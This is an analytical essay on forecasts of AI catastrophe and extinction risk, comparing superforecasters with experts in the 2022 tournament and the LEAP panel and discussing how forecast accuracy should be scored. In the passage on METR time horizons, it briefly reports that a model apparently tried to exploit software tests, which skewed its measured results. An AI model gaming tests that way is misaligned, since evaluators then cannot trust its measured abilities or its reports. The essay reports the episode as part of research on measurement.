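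Differences like these multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar lists beside the tournament's, reasoned in steps about AI systems able to plan and seek power. He gave a 65% chance that such systems become feasible by 2070, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions prove much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some of the dangerous ones do enormous damage. Each figure assumes the earlier steps. The product is

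0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%

A skeptic who halved every figure would get 0.8%, a sixteenth as much. The two could find each other's number at each step slightly off but reasonable, and still reach very different final estimates.

The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, like this one. They preferred to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The world usually changes slowly, and no technology has wiped out humanity. Skeptics pointed out that people had overestimated what the internet would do for economic growth, and that AI had a long history of disappointed hopes. Superforecasters are good at questions about elections and wars in large part because they use base rates, so it's natural that they used one here.

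It is hard to choose which past events count as similar. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for things that have never happened, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n cases without the event. If AI is one more invention after a thousand harmless ones, the chance that it kills everyone is about 0.1%, close to the skeptics' figure. If the only fair comparisons are ten technologies as important as farming or electricity, the chance is about 8%. Both calculations use the same history, which includes no human extinctions. That is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record one.

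The worried participants rejected both lists. They compared humans facing AI to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, which also gives a base rate, and a high one. But people build AI and choose how to train, test and use it, while the mammals had no such control over humans. The comparison is strongest if those choices fail, and whether they will is in dispute.

Neither side can derive its starting point from the data. The skeptics' approach has the better record on ordinary questions, and it is a common mistake to ignore it because this time is different. But a base rate drawn from tools is weak evidence about machines that act on their own. A reasonable person could treat both comparisons as partly right and estimate the risk anywhere between the two groups' figures, perhaps at a few percent.

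### Who took part and what they knew

The experts were a convenience sample. The institute wrote to laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and analysts then decided who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger accepts the criticism of the sample and adds that the experts were probably younger than most people would expect. He would now sample from a defined list, as Katja Grace's team does.

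He replies that the experts' figures were in line with earlier expert estimates, and that selection could also have worked the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so the ones who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The nuclear figures also count against the objection. Ord, a leading thinker in effective altruism, puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century at 0.1%. The tournament's nuclear specialists gave 0.55% for extinction alone, so they can't simply have been repeating the movement's views. The objection is still relevant to the AI figures, because the movement is known for its alarm about AI. The published medians for AI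 specialists would be more useful if the institute split them by whether people had ties to the movement.

The opposite complaint is that the superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. McCluskey found that many of them saw recent progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. One doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, until McCluskey pointed to existing research on the problem. But McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did. If that was typical, the "AI specialists" knew more about AI risk than about building AI, and the tournament is poor evidence of what engineers think.

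Ignorance can explain only part of the superforecasters' low figures. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of them superforecasters, stayed near 0.1% even after studying the subject at length. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts made similar forecasts of AI's scores on three standard tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-run questions from all subjects that had resolved by mid-2025, though superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

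The forecasts are also old. Participants last changed them on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% in July 2023. Alexander calculated that if the superforecasters' estimate had risen by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%. He doubted that it would have risen that much, because most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about what would follow. When the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, they had mostly not changed their minds. That was more than three years ago, and much of what they expected by mid-century has happened since.

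Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He lowered his estimate to 20–25% after seeing that two groups of capable people both gave far lower numbers. He didn't lower it further, partly because he found the skeptical arguments that McCluskey reported weak. He noted that he was following the participants' example, since each group had seen the other's numbers and kept its own.

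## The expert panel surveyed since 2025

Unlike the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is still running. Its members have answered a new set of questions about AI roughly once a month since June 2025, and the panel should continue for at least three years. Because the same people keep answering, the institute can track how their views change as AI does. It can also check who was right, since many of the questions resolve within a few years. The institute compares people who know about AI or its effects with people who have good forecasting records.

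### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three rounds: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people whom a government might consult, so it invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to frontier models and think tank staff. Half of the computer scientists have more than about 7,100 citations, whereas researchers can qualify for Grace's survey with a single paper. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

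Each round has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a round, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, and superforecasters earn $1,000. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and for good written reasoning.

About 7% of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists took part. Of those, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and staff of the top AI companies were about half as common among respondents as among those invited. The institute corrects for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights barely changed the main results of the first three rounds. But those rounds were about AI progress, science and adoption, and ties to effective altruism may matter more when the question is about catastrophe. Weighting also can't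 correct for how worried people were before they joined.

In the same three rounds, the four professions gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. So experts who worked more closely with the technology expected it to advance about as fast as the other experts did. Experts as a whole expected slightly more progress than superforecasters and considerably more than the public.

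### The risk round of 2026

In the ninth round, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the panel forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe in two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

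| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. The difference may be smaller for the later dates because the scenarios cover progress only until 2030. If AI is still only an assistant then, people have another seventy years before 2100 in which to build something dangerous.

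Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5 points for other causes. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Since the AI risk in that scenario was 2%, the total would be about 7%, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. Medians don't add up exactly, but the experts seem to think that faster progress raises the risk from AI and leaves the other risks about the same. Some panelists rejected the split between AI and other causes, arguing that AI will soon play a part in almost any catastrophe.

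The panel thought a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people (one airliner crash would be enough) or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to involve a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. For the median expert, that means an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

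The AI risk specialists in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study were more pessimistic than LEAP's broader group of experts. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, higher than LEAP's experts put the chance of catastrophe from all routes combined. The Delphi study set a far higher threshold for deaths than LEAP did, but it also counted intangible harms.

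The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the previous round, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters were the most hopeful group, but they also gave the highest probability to an AI event that kills 50 people.

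### Whether the gap of 2022 remains

In 2022 the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, almost six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The institute's summary of the 2026 round gives catastrophe medians for experts but not for superforecasters, so the two groups can't be compared directly. The experts' figures aren't quite comparable with those of 2022 either. Both studies defined catastrophe the same way, but participants in the 2022 tournament gave a single overall probability, while the LEAP figures are conditional on a particular speed of progress.

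An expert's overall probability is an average of their probabilities in the different scenarios, so if no expert thinks slower progress is more dangerous, the median overall probability for 2100 should be between 2% and 10%. Even if every LEAP expert were certain of rapid progress, their median would be slightly below the 2022 specialists' 12%.

That probably has more to do with which experts were chosen than with any drop in alarm across the field. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup. LEAP's weighting reduces the share of people with ties to the movement to about 12%, and economists, few of whom work on AI risk, count for a quarter of the total.

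If superforecasters still gave about 2%, the LEAP experts' figure would be at most five times theirs and possibly much closer. The superforecasters' other answers in the risk round don't suggest a gap, since they were more pessimistic than experts about the smaller disaster. But the groups also agreed on ordinary matters in 2022 and still differed widely on extinction. Some gap probably remains but is probably smaller than in 2022, mainly because the institute chose its experts differently.

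### Superforecasters' shorter timelines

In the tournament, the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system in 2060, 14 years later than the median AI specialist. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. Several of the questions used a measure from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization times skilled people on software tasks and then estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. The panel forecast the length at 80% reliability:

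| Median forecast, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI can do 8-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

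The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree this century, but there is a 20% chance that it won't. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points gives about 2057.

The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from a question the institute asked twice, nine months apart. Panelists predicted how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between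 the groups. Superforecasters had hardly changed their minds after months of argument in the tournament, but that argument was about extinction. They may find it easier to accept that AI will be important than that it will kill people.

### How the early forecasts have turned out

In the second round, in August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems of which only one had been solved at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, the top quarter of experts gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter at most 30%. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems.

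On the 2040 question, an 81% forecast now has a Brier score of 0.04, the 60% median has 0.16 and a 30% forecast has 0.49. The proof is less decisive than those scores suggest, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. It favors the optimists' view of AI by a factor of 2.7, the ratio of 81% to 30%. The 2030 forecasts are more informative, because the top quarter gave at least 50% and the bottom quarter at most 10%, a factor of at least five.

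Some forecasts for the earlier dates were low because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. Many panelists thought this made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible, regardless of what AI could do. Others gave low forecasts because they thought current AI systems couldn't do the deep conceptual work these problems need, a claim that now looks wrong. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers overall, so the proof is little help in judging which group forecasts AI better.

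A coding forecast proved wrong much sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% amounts to about two, so solving three more problems was enough to make their forecast wrong by five years.

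The forecasts of METR's measure for the end of 2026 were also too low. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast. The record had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, models would go from 3.1 hours to the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours in about three weeks.

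It is hard to say how far models have since passed those forecasts, because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and Mythos Preview had already reached that length at 50% reliability. In June, METR's task-length estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit the tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considered none of these figures reliable. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

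A forecaster who underestimated these scores could still be right about AI's effects on the world. METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers a computer could check, which suits current AI. In the November tests, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data on its own work shows much slower growth from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

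In the risk round, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

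### Separating speed from danger

If panelists underestimate how fast AI is advancing, they may also underestimate the danger, and conditional forecasts show by how much. With only two scenarios,

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe, if slow)

Suppose one person thinks rapid progress is 60% likely and would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, while another thinks it is 10% likely and would carry a 25% chance. Both put the chance at 1% if progress is slow. Their overall estimates are both 3.4%, so a survey that asked only for overall probabilities would miss their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is and how dangerous it would be. If progress then turned out to be rapid, the first person's estimate would rise to 5% and the second's to 25%.

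The experts' medians for 2100 suggest that even a large disagreement about the speed of AI progress would explain less than half of the almost sixfold ratio found in 2022. Someone who accepts the 2% and 10% figures and gives rapid progress a 10% chance has an overall probability of 2.8%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% brings the overall probability to 6.8%, about 2.4 times as much. The rest of the gap would have to come from different views of how dangerous AI is at a given level of ability. This division is only approximate, because people who agree about 2030 can still disagree about how fast AI will improve afterward.

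*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress. But even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, economists expected the economy to grow by only 3.5% a year. The experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive. People may disagree about catastrophe for other reasons, but the skeptics and worried participants in the adversarial collaboration also differed mainly on what would follow powerful AI.

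Conditional forecasts don't measure cause and effect, so the experts' 10% and 2% don't mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Progress might be slow because governments cooperated to restrain it, which could make the world safer in other ways, or because a war destroyed chip factories, which would make the world more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also raises this problem. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, the institute would have to ask about a particular policy and tell forecasters to hold everything else fixed.

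Forecasts can also depend on conditions more specific than "rapid progress by 2030". In a pilot by METR (2025) and the institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast how much AI would speed up its own development, and how that would affect society, given several hypothetical results of AI evaluations. Evaluators can obtain such results within months. The forecasters would then have to change their estimates as they had said they would, or explain why they hadn't.

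## Whether more accurate forecasters are less alarmed

To test whether forecasting skill lowers alarm, researchers can score individuals on questions that have already resolved and check whether those with better scores are less worried. This is a more direct test than comparing superforecasters with domain experts. Those groups also differ in training, social circles and starting assumptions, so the gap between them doesn't show that skill lowers alarm. Skill here means short-run accuracy, except where researchers measured intersubjective accuracy, which is how well someone predicts what other forecasters will say.

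### Scoring the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. (The total apparently counts each date as a separate question.) The resolved questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, a person that far above the median beats 57 people in 100.

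The participants did have some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around third from the bottom in a group of a hundred. But individual participants couldn't beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

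Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a difference over five times the gap between groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, and it didn't beat the trend.

The groups' mistakes on climate technology help to explain why they tied:

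| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both climate technology and AI, which made them less accurate on hydrogen but more accurate on AI. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, so this may be a coincidence. But if experts tend to expect rapid change in their own field, the overall tie in accuracy between experts and superforecasters depends on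 how many questions came from fields that moved quickly.

### Accuracy and estimates of long-run risk

The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about AI or the other risks.

The institute divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and plotted each quarter's median estimate of each risk by 2100. It calculated the uncertainty in those medians by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample from the people in a quarter and takes the sample's median. Each sample is the same size as the quarter, and the same person can be drawn more than once. The middle 95% of the resulting medians form the 95% confidence interval.

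These intervals can't be narrow for AI, because each quarter has at most 42 people and they disagree widely. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a quarter give answers within a factor of ten of their median. The 95% interval would then extend a factor of about 2.4 either side of the median, and two quarters would have to differ by a factor of about 3.4 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. The assumed spread is a guess, but a reasonable one for people whose estimates of extinction can differ a thousandfold. So the result is good evidence against a very strong effect of skill, such as one large enough to produce the eightfold gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on extinction, but not against a twofold or threefold effect.

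Luck in the scores could also hide a real relationship. Each participant answered only some of the short-run questions, so a few lucky guesses could move someone up a quartile. If only a third of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, the measured correlation between skill and alarm would be √(1/3), or about 58%, of the true one. A true correlation of −0.25 would then appear as about −0.14. With 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 could easily be due to chance.

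Another problem is that nearly all the participants were good forecasters by ordinary standards. Forecasting skill could therefore explain a difference in alarm between the participants and the public without explaining much of the difference among the participants.

On the other hand, the questions should have suited the skeptics. People who expected little to change had an advantage on many of them, and such people probably also give low probabilities of catastrophe. If skepticism about AI risk came from good general judgment, the skeptics should have scored noticeably better on these questions, but they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe. That seems right, and it weakens the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimates, which is their record on other questions.

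### The AI questions alone

On four tests of AI ability, the experts did clearly better. Three of the tests measure language models: MATH has competition problems, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened:

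| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups thought all four outcomes were more likely not to happen, so it would be wrong to say that the experts saw them coming. For the Olympiad, the Brier scores are

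Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Both Brier scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The scores also make the two groups look more alike than they were, because forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% are both far from 100%.

The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is a better measure of how much the result should change an observer's opinion. Here it is 8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7 in the experts' favor. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79%. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favored the superforecasters, but only by 0.977 / 0.914 ≈ 1.07.

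The four questions were not independent, because all four outcomes depended on language models and their successors improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be very strong evidence if the questions were independent, but it largely counts the same surprise four times. The combined ratio is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65.

Forecasting test scores more accurately doesn't make the experts right about extinction either. Anyone who underestimated how fast AI would improve has a reason to raise their estimate of the danger, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. But the experts underestimated it too, and much of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, which mathematics tests can't settle.

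It would help to know whether the people who did best on the AI questions were more worried about AI than the rest. The correlations in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary use accuracy across all subjects, and forecasting hydrogen prices well is little evidence that someone can judge AI. Across the whole tournament, people who did well on the AI questions were probably more worried on average, because the AI specialists were both more worried and more accurate on these questions. But their higher scores would be weak evidence of skill, because when every surprise is in the same direction, someone who always expects AI to succeed soon will score better than someone who thinks carefully about each question.

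A fair test needs some questions on which AI fell short of expectations and some on which it exceeded them. LEAP could provide such a test, because its members have forecast AI adoption and investment as well as AI's abilities, and in mid-2026 they also gave probabilities of catastrophe. Once enough of the questions resolve, the institute could compare each member's accuracy with their probability of catastrophe.

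### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. This seemed to show that better forecasters worry less, but intersubjective accuracy differs in an important way from the kind of accuracy scored in 2025.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. But researchers can check a prediction of other people's forecasts as soon as those people answer.

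The tournament used a version of a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organizer splits forecasters with strong records into two separate teams, asks each person to predict the other team's median, and gives larger prizes for closer predictions. The hope is that the easiest way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the right answer.

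Their example has three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who alone gave a different number would lose. Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone does. If they also expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their only way to win is to do the work themselves.

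That last assumption is doubtful for AI risk. Capable people in the tournament worked on the question for months, and their estimates were still far apart. A participant trying to predict the superforecasters' median therefore had to know what superforecasters think, and finding the correct probability of extinction might not have helped.

The method's inventors also point out that a forecaster who believes everyone else is too optimistic earns more by predicting the optimistic number than by correcting it. A forecaster with private information, such as an article in a language few people read, does better to ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. To solve the second problem, the inventors suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this assumes that they search independently and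 that anyone who finds the article recognizes its importance.

The earlier test on members of the public is good evidence that the incentive works on questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues also had superforecasters use the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, and they judge that the ranking holds up well in hindsight. This shows that paying people in this way can produce good forecasts. It does not show that whoever best predicts other people's views of the risk of extinction from AI also judges that risk best.

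The pattern in the tournament was large, as these medians from Hadshar show:

| AI risk by 2100 | All in the group | Top fifth by intersubjective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI specialists | 3% | 0.24% |

The top fifth of the AI specialists included only five people, so each median for that group is one person's answer. The top fifth of the superforecasters included 16 people.

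The measure may simply reward people for being close to the group's view. People often use their own opinion as a guide to what others think. Suppose that a participant's prediction of the group median is a mixture of the true median and their own belief, with a weight *w* on their own belief. Then

error = *w* × (own belief − group median)

Suppose the median is 0.4% and *w* is a quarter. A participant who believes the risk is zero misses the median by 0.1 percentage points. One who believes it is 20% misses by 4.9 points, an error about 2,400 times as large once squared. Nobody can be far below a median of 0.4%, so only the worried participants can make big errors. They would score worse even if they were just as good at judging AI.

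This would also explain why the top scorers could have medians below those of their groups, since a belief that is too low barely hurts a forecaster's score. The explanation also fits Karger and colleagues' finding that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. They could have misjudged other people's views and still been right about AI.

Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, which gave them an advantage unrelated to predicting future events. That familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because experts who scored higher also tended to give lower risk estimates. The experts with low estimates may have been better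 at predicting superforecasters because they already thought like them.

The finding has influenced how other researchers use the tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, prefers the superforecasters' estimates to the domain experts' for three reasons: the link between intersubjective accuracy and lower estimates, signs of a pessimism bias among people with high estimates, and scant evidence from track records. The 2025 scoring weakens this case. If intersubjective accuracy measured general forecasting skill, and more skilled forecasters gave lower estimates, then people with lower estimates should also have done better on the 38 questions about the world. They didn't, although the scores are noisy enough to hide a modest advantage.

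### Accurate forecasters who are worried

Some forecasters with excellent records are quite alarmed. The forecasters Scott Alexander singled out after his 2023 forecasting contest included Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, the combined forecast from Metaculus and, more tentatively, the forecaster Peter Wildeford. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader also warned that this is a tiny sample of people who may share a community and its opinions.

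In a larger example, an AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

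Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good on technical tests and poor on company revenue:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
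| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast is impressive because the best score was only 2% when the survey opened, and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Being worried about AI clearly doesn't prevent people from forecasting it well. But this task was easier than the one in the 2022 tournament, because the forecasts covered about one year instead of nearly three, and by the end of 2024 it was already obvious that AI was improving quickly. The survey also had no comparison group of skeptics.

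The respondents weren't especially prone to false alarms. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and the largest error was underestimating the chance of a rise in the weapons rating. Three questions are too few to prove much, and OpenAI sets the ratings itself. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

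Epoch AI also compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on the tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Expected timing is only an indirect measure of alarm, because a person can expect powerful AI soon and think it will be safe. The comparison also leaves out most real skeptics about timing, since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040.

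Even accurate forecasts of test scores may not separate the two camps, because people in both could correctly predict the same score and still disagree as much as before. The review mentions Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AI needs several more decades. An important difference between them is how much they think can be learned from test scores about progress toward machines that can do everything.

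Murphy and colleagues made a similar comparison for members of the public on the LEAP panel, between their accuracy in earlier studies and their forecasts about AI. They used rank correlations, which measure how closely people's ranking on accuracy matches their ranking on each forecast. On every question the correlation was between −0.2 and 0.27, so past accuracy explains at most about 7% of the variation in the forecast rankings.

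The direction also varied. More accurate people expected slower progress in AI drug discovery, self-driving taxis and AI's share of electricity use, but they expected more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship. They also thought AI was less likely to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. That question hasn't formally resolved, but AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts in favor of the less accurate people. This is only one question, though, and the correlation was weak. None of the questions was about catastrophe, because Murphy's team wanted to know whether careless answers explained the gap between the public and the experts. Still, if skill affected alarm by making people expect slower progress, it should have lowered the forecasts more consistently.

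### Why survival would settle so little

It is tempting to think that time will show which group was right about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecasters, who gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance, will have beaten the AI specialists, who gave it 3%. But the likelihood ratio in their favor will be only

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.027

Someone who initially thought the two groups equally credible would, after a century without extinction, give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of having had the better estimate. The evidence from the Olympiad result was about as strong as the evidence from 50 such centuries, since 1.027 must be multiplied by itself about 50 times to reach 3.7. The catastrophe forecasts are further apart, at 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the specialists, but a century without an AI catastrophe would still favor the superforecasters by a factor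 of only 1.11. Extinction would favor the specialists by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be able to score the forecasts.

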